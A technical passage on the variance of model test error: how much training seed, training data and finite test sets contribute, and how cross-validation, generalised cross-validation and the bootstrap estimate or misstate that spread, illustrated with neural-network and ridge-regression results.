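Two equally good fitted models can still score differently on a finite test set because they make mistakes on different examples. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much of the variation between runs came from this. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the random seed. After the longest training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points.

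Most of this variation did not carry over to other images. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. Those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

To estimate the variation over the whole distribution, let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify test image i. If the runs' mistakes on different images were independent, the variance of the error rate on m images would be (1/m²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). This shrinks to zero as m grows, so it says nothing about differences in quality between the models. Anything beyond it means that some runs are better on many images at once. Jordan therefore estimates the variance of the true error rate as

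(m/(m − 1)) × (variance on the test set − (1/m²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)),

and proves that the estimate is unbiased. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Jordan fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes of it 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning.

| Training | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread over the distribution |
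|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the fully trained image classifier, the relative spread of the error rate is 2.7% on the 10,000-image test set but only 0.6% over the distribution. Retraining with new seeds and keeping the best score would therefore mostly select a model that happened to do well on those images. For BERT-Large, the same procedure would find a better model, because almost all the variation in test scores reflects differences in error over the distribution.

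Test-set spread is also a poor warning sign when instability is just beginning. Doubling the image classifier's learning rate from its best value raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan's estimate of the variance over the distribution rose fivefold. In an experiment with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the estimated variance was at least six times larger on three sets of images that differed systematically from the training data than on ordinary test images. A stable error on data like the training set therefore doesn't guarantee a stable error on other kinds of data.

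Finite test sets cannot explain the peaks that Zhan and colleagues found. Kin8nm has about 2,460 test examples. Even if each example's score varied independently between runs by as much as the mean score, the relative spread of the average would be only about 2%, far below 40%.

### Repeated training of language models

Training a language model is expensive, so most recent measurements use few runs and change only the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set, with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same documents. The seed changed the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

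Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds. But two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and worse final accuracy. The outliers' weights began to change in an unusual way long before their scores dropped. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time.

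The runs also differed on individual questions far more than one would expect from their accuracies. Agreement on answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In linear regression, predictions can likewise be unstable while the total error is stable.

Seed variation matters less when the effect under study is large. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model learns better from text if it first trains on artificial strings of nested symbols. With three seeds, the ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and training on the artificial strings first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain is several times larger than the variation between seeds, so a single pair of runs would have shown it.

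Fine-tuning can be much less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports the variance of accuracy over five seeds on two collections of language tasks. The standard deviations on the three most variable tasks are 3.5 to 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better than the others.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise repeats a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed. The variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error expected for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Jordan's formula shows that this variation must include real differences in quality, because if the runs' mistakes on different questions were independent, the standard deviation on 1,000 questions would be at most 1.6 points, or about ±3.1 points for 95% of runs. In its earlier comparisons, the paper had attributed any difference between two single runs to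 the training recipe.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) varied the data by taking a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finishing the training three times, each on a separate set of text. Average scores on ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, though one benchmark ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The runs share their initial weights and the first 90% of their data, so the standard deviation of the averages, 0.1 points, probably understates how much three independent runs would differ.

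### What a change of seed leaves out

Jordan also trained a regularised linear classifier repeatedly with different seeds, and its accuracy hardly varied. The training loss of such a model has a single minimum, and every run reaches it. For the same reason, changing only the seed does not change the test error of ridge regression, even when a new training set would change it considerably.

In a neural network, the data and the seed both matter. Lin and Dobriban separate their effects with the analysis of variance, which assigns part of the variance to each source alone and the rest to interactions. Data and initialisation interact when, for example, one set of initial weights works well with one training set and badly with another. Lin and Dobriban's simplest network has a random first layer that stays fixed and a second layer fitted by ridge regression. The table gives the values of their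 formulas for 1,000 examples with 1,250 features, 1,000 units in the first layer, signal strength 1, noise standard deviation 0.3 and a penalty of 0.01.

| Source of variance in the predictions | Amount | New seed, same data | New data, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs alone | 0.14 | | 0.14 |
| Initialisation alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | |
| Inputs and label noise together | 0.17 | | 0.17 |
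| Inputs and initialisation together | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All three together | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

The last two columns show how much of the variance an experimenter would find on average by changing only the seed or only the data. Changing the seed alone misses 21% of the variance. If the first layer had 1,250 units, it would keep all the information in the inputs, the network would reduce to ordinary ridge regression, and changing the seed alone would miss all of the variance.

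The two partial results add up to more than the total because both include the interactions. If an analyst removes the sources one at a time, the interaction between data and initialisation is counted with whichever of the two is removed first, so a claim such as "most of the variance comes from initialisation" can depend on the order of removal.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models with 300 million parameters. With five runs per condition and a fixed validation set, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted separately, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.0105 when both changed. The difference could be due to a strong interaction between the sources or to chance, because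 a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about 35%.

The percentages from Lin and Dobriban's formulas apply to predictions, and the corresponding shares for test error may be quite different. The accounting itself applies to any quantity computed from independent random draws, including test error:

variance of test error = average variance between seeds + variance between training sets of the seed-averaged error.

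Jordan's 0.033 points is an estimate of the variation due to the seed for one training set. Estimating the variation due to the training set requires new training sets, with several seeds for each. Zhan and colleagues changed the seed and the training set together, so their results give only the total variation.

### From linear regression to neural networks

The Efron–Stein inequality assumes nothing about the form of the model, so it applies to neural networks too. But applying it to single runs could give a useless bound, because a tiny change can alter the course of a network's training. Jordan's replication of earlier experiments confirms that very small changes to the initial weights are enough to produce the usual variation between runs. Leaving out one training example could therefore change a single run as much as a new seed does, and the bound would add up n such changes. Averaging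 over seeds first avoids this problem, because the inequality then bounds the variance between training sets by how much each example changes the seed-averaged error.

For ridge regression, algebra shows that this change is of order 1/n. No comparable result covers neural networks in general. When only the last layer is trained, as in random-feature regression, the fit is linear in its coefficients and the ridge bounds apply under their usual conditions. The bounds may also be a good guide when all the weights are trained but barely move from their starting values. When the weights move far, the exact distributions and the formulas based on effective dimension are only analogies. *PolyPythias* reports outliers at its largest model size, so a large parameter count does not guarantee stability.

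Neural networks also have sources of variation that linear regression lacks. The units in a hidden layer are interchangeable, and if they start out nearly identical, they must diverge before the network can learn a complicated rule. Barber studied networks that learn from a stream of single examples and found that the variation between runs was relatively large around when the units diverged. The more alike the units were at the start, the larger the variation became, until the average no longer described the training. A constraint that pushed the units apart reduced both the variation and the training time.

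## What one data set reveals about its own test error

An experimenter with real data usually cannot draw a second data set. They can estimate the test error by holding out part of the data as a test set or by cross-validation, which uses every example for both training and testing. Neither estimate by itself shows how much the error would change with a new training set.

### The noise of a finite test set

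Suppose we estimate one fitted model's test error by averaging its squared prediction errors on m held-out examples. If the prediction errors are Gaussian, as they are for Gaussian inputs and noise, each squared error has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. The average therefore has a relative standard deviation of √(2/m), or about 4.5% at m = 1,000, whatever the values of n and p. If the prediction errors have excess kurtosis κ, the relative standard deviation is √((2 + κ)/m).

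The measured error also depends on the training set. If s is the relative spread of the total test error, the two sources combine to a relative variance of

s² + (2/m)(1 + s²).

For ordinary least squares with 200 examples and 100 Gaussian features, the excess error varies by 20% between training sets and the total test error by 10%.

| Test examples m | Test-set noise | Training-set spread | Combined |
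|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 10% | 10% |

With 1,000 test examples, the training set causes most of the variation. For ordinary least squares with n training examples and p features, the training set and the test set contribute equally when the number of test examples is about m = n(n − p)/p. This is 200 test examples here, but about 199,000 for a model with five features and 1,000 training examples, so any test set of ordinary size would hide the differences between training sets for that model.

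The same noise is larger relative to the excess error than to the total test error. With 1,000 test examples, the noise is 0.09σ² for the 100-feature model, whose excess error is about σ². For the five-feature model, it is 0.045σ², which is nine times that model's excess error.

### How many examples to hold out

Every example in the test set is one fewer for training. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1995), in *Finite-size effects and optimal test set size in linear perceptrons*, found that the best test-set size grows either in proportion to the number of features or as its 2/3 power. Barber defines the best size as the one that minimises the expected error plus one standard deviation of the test-set noise. For a noiseless perceptron with p features and L examples in total, where L is below p, it is approximately

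½ · (2(p − L))^(2/3).

With 400 features and 200 examples, the formula gives 27, and the exact minimum is 24.

The best test set size grows as the 2/3 power of p when the labels have little noise or the penalty is strong. It grows in proportion to p when the penalty is too weak and training on all the data would bring the training set close to the interpolation threshold. Extra training examples would then raise the error, so they are more useful for testing.

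For ordinary least squares with 1,000 examples and 100 features, holding out about 225 examples minimizes Barber's criterion. The exact number hardly matters, since any test set of 150 to 300 examples comes within 1% of the minimum. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, the best share to hold out falls from 23% to 13%.

*Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (Dubbs, 2021) uses a different criterion, that the measured error should equal the actual noise in the labels. For Gaussian inputs, the resulting training-set size is the root of a quartic polynomial that depends only on the number of examples and features.

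### Leave-one-out and generalised cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one example, and averages the squared misses on the omitted examples. For ridge regression, one fit is enough. Let H = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that turns the labels into fitted values. In the earlier leave-one-out algebra, the miss on an omitted example was rᵢ = (1 + hᵢ)eᵢ, where eᵢ is the miss of the full fit. Since Hᵢᵢ = hᵢ/(1 + hᵢ), this is the same as eᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ), and the estimate is

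LOO = (1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ))².

Generalised cross-validation, or GCV, replaces each Hᵢᵢ with the average of them all:

GCV = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ² / (1 − Tr(H)/n)².

In large problems that meet the conditions of the ridge theorems, the hᵢ are nearly equal, so the two estimates nearly agree. The denominator term 1 − Tr(H)/n is close to λ/λ*, the ratio of the actual penalty to the effective penalty, so GCV multiplies the training error by about (λ*/λ)². In the earlier example with two groups of features, λ was 0.5 and λ* was 1, so a training error of about 0.32 corresponds to a test error of 1.28.

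With no penalty and more features than examples, the training error is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, uses the limit as λ goes to zero, which with K = XXᵀ simplifies to

GCV(0) = n · yᵀK⁻²y / (Tr K⁻¹)².

A model that fits every training label exactly still leaves enough information in its data to estimate its test error.

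*Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that GCV converges almost surely to the test error of the fitted model in the proportional regime. The inputs may have a general covariance whose eigenvalues stay between positive bounds, but p/n must not tend to 1. The convergence is uniform over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values. Uniformity matters because analysts often choose the penalty that minimises GCV. If GCV is within δ of the test error at every penalty, the chosen penalty's test error is at most 2δ above the lowest available.

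Shinkyu extends the result to labels that are not exactly linear in the features, as long as the mean squared departure from linearity tends to zero. In one example, the label jumps by p with probability 1/p³. In simulations with 100 examples and 10 to 4,000 features, ridge regression predicted about as well with the penalty chosen by GCV as with the best penalty. *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) extends GCV and leave-one-out to the whole distribution of a model's prediction errors, which shows how often large errors occur.

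For other losses and penalties, Xu, Maleki and colleagues (2019), in *Consistent Risk Estimation in Moderately High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that leave-one-out is consistent when n/p tends to a constant above 1. They also prove it for an approximation that needs only one fit. Cross-validation with a few large folds is not consistent in this regime, because each model trains on a noticeably smaller data set. The exact mean for Gaussian data gives the size of this bias for ordinary least squares with 200 examples and 100 features:

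| Scheme | Examples per fit | Expected estimate, in units of σ² | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Ten folds | 180 | 2.27 | 13% |
| Five folds | 160 | 2.69 | 34% |
| Two folds | 100 | infinite | infinite |

With 2,000 examples and 1,000 features, the bias of five-fold cross-validation is still 33%, although the total test error varies by only 3.2% between training sets.

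### Which test error does cross-validation estimate?

Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise, cross-validation cannot detect whether a particular training set produced an unusually good or bad model.

Adding a linear function of the features to the labels shifts every least-squares fit by the same function, so the errors on held-out examples don't change. For given inputs, the cross-validation estimate therefore depends only on the residuals, which are the full fit's errors on its own training examples. If the noise is Gaussian, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients once the inputs are fixed, and the excess error depends only on the coefficients. So for given inputs, the estimate is independent of the model's own test error. As Bates and colleagues put it, the analyst has no reason to prefer cross-validation on the actual labels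 to cross-validation on another set of labels for the same inputs.

In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 100 examples and 20 features, the correlation between the ten-fold cross-validation estimate and the error of the fitted model was below 1%. The same independence holds for two bootstrap estimates, and for the estimate from a data split when the model is then refitted on all the data. Regularisation weakens this independence. With ridge regression, the correlation reached 15% at large penalties, which they attribute to less overfitting.

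The comparison can be worked out exactly for GCV when the data are Gaussian. For ordinary least squares, the sum of squared residuals is distributed as σ²χ²(n − p), and GCV is this sum times n/(n − p)². GCV therefore has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(n − p)), and it is independent of the fitted model's test error. The last two columns of the table below give the root-mean-square difference between GCV and each target. All errors are in units of σ².

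| n | p | Expected test error | Spread of fitted models' errors | GCV against expected error | GCV against fitted model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.11 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The theorems of Patil and Shinkyu and the result of Bates and colleagues are compatible because the test error concentrates. With 2,000 examples, the fitted model's error is nearly always close to the expected error, so an accurate estimate of one is also accurate for the other. With 20 examples, the two errors can differ greatly, and GCV gives no information about the difference.

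In the proportional regime, the ratio between the last two columns tends to √(1 + p/n), or 1.22 when p is half of n, because the noise in GCV and the spread of the fitted models' errors shrink at the same rate. If p stays fixed while n grows, the ratio approaches 1, because the model's error varies by only about 1/n while GCV varies by about 1/√n.

A separate test set can show whether the fitted model is better or worse than average, because its examples play no part in the fit. To do this reliably, it needs well over n(n − p)/p examples. At that size, the noise in the estimated test error is about as large as the spread in test error between training sets.

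### Error bars for a cross-validation estimate

The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the n squared left-out misses divided by √n. This treats the misses as independent, but every example helps train the models that predict the others. Bates and colleagues write a₁ for the variance of one squared miss, a₂ for the covariance of two from the same fold and a₃ for the covariance of two from different folds. With K folds, the variance of the average is

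(1/n) · (a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃).

The usual formula for the variance of a cross-validation estimate keeps only a₁ and omits the covariances, which are typically positive. No unbiased estimate of the full variance can be computed from a single run of cross-validation.

With 200 examples and 100 features, the usual formula gives the leave-one-out estimate a relative standard error of about 10%, when it is actually about 14%. A nominal 90% interval built from that formula would contain the expected test error only about three-quarters of the time, and the fitted model's error about two-thirds of the time. In one experiment by Bates and colleagues on sparse classification with 90 examples and 1,000 features, nominal 90% intervals missed the fitted model's error rate 31% of the time.

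Their remedy, nested cross-validation, directly measures how far off cross-validation is. It sets aside one fold, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the estimate with the average error on the fold set aside. It then squares the difference and subtracts the part due to noise in that fold. Averaging over many random splits gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation. For the lasso with 100 examples and 500 features, the share of nominal 90% intervals that missed the fitted model's error fell from 27% to 5%. The procedure requires about a thousand times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation.

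These wider intervals describe the uncertainty of the estimate. They do not measure how much the test error varies between training sets.

### Why resampling can misstate the spread

The differences in error between cross-validation folds don't reliably show how much test error varies between training sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples, so the fitted models are more alike than models trained on fresh data. The test folds are also small. With 200 examples, each fold has 20, which gives test-set noise of 32%. Independent training sets of 180 examples would produce a spread of only 12% in the total test error, so most of the variation between folds would remain even if the fitted models were identical.

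Splitting the data in half, then training on each half and testing on the other, gives two test errors from training sets that share no examples. For a noiseless perceptron with 64 features, Barber found that the covariance between these errors was about a tenth of their variance. The runs thus behave almost independently, but there are only two, and each trains on half the examples.

The bootstrap draws n examples from the data with replacement, refits the model and repeats. A bootstrap sample contains each original example with probability about 63%, so 200 draws give about 126 distinct examples. For a model with 100 features, 126 examples is much closer to the interpolation threshold than 200. Ordinary least squares has a mean excess error of 4σ² on 126 fresh examples, compared with 1.01σ² on 200. A large-n calculation that allows for the repeated examples gives nearly the same figure,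 3.9σ². The bootstrap fits therefore vary far more than fits to fresh training sets of 200.

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, found that the two most common bootstraps for regression give inaccurate confidence intervals when p/n is not close to zero. Resampling whole examples makes the intervals far too wide. With Gaussian data and p half of n, it overstates the variance of a coefficient by a factor of about 2.9. Keeping the inputs fixed and resampling the residuals makes the intervals far too narrow, because the variance of the residuals is only σ²(1 − p/n), which is half the noise variance σ² when p is half of n. They propose corrections that bring the coverage close to its nominal level.

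The same loss of distinct examples can distort bootstrap estimates of the test error. Bates and colleagues drew samples of 50 communities from a data set on US crime rates and fitted a sparse linear model. The true mean error was 0.029, and cross-validation averaged 0.031. The out-of-bag estimate, which tests each bootstrap fit on the examples it omitted, averaged 0.067. The .632 estimator, a common correction that mixes in the training error, still averaged 0.047.

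For ordinary least squares with Gaussian data, the exact formula gives the relative spread of the test error without resampling. In other cases, an experimenter with far more than n examples can split them into separate blocks of n, train on each block, and compute the standard deviation of the test errors. With ten blocks, this estimate is uncertain by about 24%.

### Comparing two methods on shared training sets

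When the goal is to find the better of two methods, training both on the same data removes much of the variation. If their errors A and B each have standard deviation s and their correlation across training sets is ρ, then

Var(A − B) = 2s²(1 − ρ).

Averaging over k training sets divides this variance by k. For the average difference to be twice its standard error when the true difference is d, the experimenter needs

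k = 8s²(1 − ρ)/d².

The earlier example had expected errors of 1.10 and 1.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. With separate training sets (ρ = 0), comparing one run of each method gives the wrong ranking about 24% of the time if the errors are roughly normal, and by the formula each method needs eight runs. With shared training sets and ρ = 0.9, comparing a single pair of runs gives the wrong ranking about 1% of the time.

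The correlation depends on how similar the methods are. Suppose one analyst fits ordinary least squares to 100 isotropic Gaussian features, k of which are irrelevant, and another leaves those k out. Both use the same 200 examples. The larger model has an excess error that is higher by

σ² · (Q(1 + F) − 2√Q · G), where Q = χ²(k)/χ²(n − p + 1) and p = 100.

The term Q is the squared length of the coefficients that the larger model gives to the irrelevant features, in units of σ². The irrelevant features also disturb the other coefficients, just as fresh label noise of variance Qσ² would. This adds QF, where F has the distribution of the smaller model's excess error at σ² = 1. The last term, in which G has mean zero, appears because the disturbance can reinforce or cancel the errors already in those coefficients. The first two terms are always positive, so the larger model has lower test error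 only when the cancellation is strong enough to outweigh them, which is unusual.

| | 50 irrelevant features | 10 irrelevant features | 1 irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, in units of σ² | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation, separate training sets | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation, shared training sets | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Wrong ranking from one run each, separate | under 0.1% | 24% | 47% |
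| Wrong ranking from one run each, shared | under 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Runs of each needed, separate | 1 | 9 | about 810 |
| Runs of each needed, shared | 1 | 2 | 17 |

Pairing helps most with a single irrelevant feature, where it cuts the work nearly fiftyfold, although a single pair is still unreliable. With 50 irrelevant features, pairing hardly matters because the models differ so much that one run of each is enough without it.

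These figures assume that the experimenter knows each model's test error exactly. With 10 irrelevant features and 1,000 test examples, using separate test sets for the two models would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.12σ² to the difference in test error, as much as remains when the models share training sets. A common test set adds only 0.04σ², because both models make large errors on the same examples.

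Barber applies the same idea to choosing between two penalties by cross-validation on one data set. The measure is the variance of the difference between the two cross-validation estimates, divided by the squared mean difference. This ratio is a quarter of the number of pairs in the formula above. For a fixed amount of computing, holding out about half the data at random separated the penalties best in three of the four cases shown. With 200 examples and 100 features, though, training on half the data puts an unpenalised fit at the interpolation threshold, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of a penalty at the full sample size.
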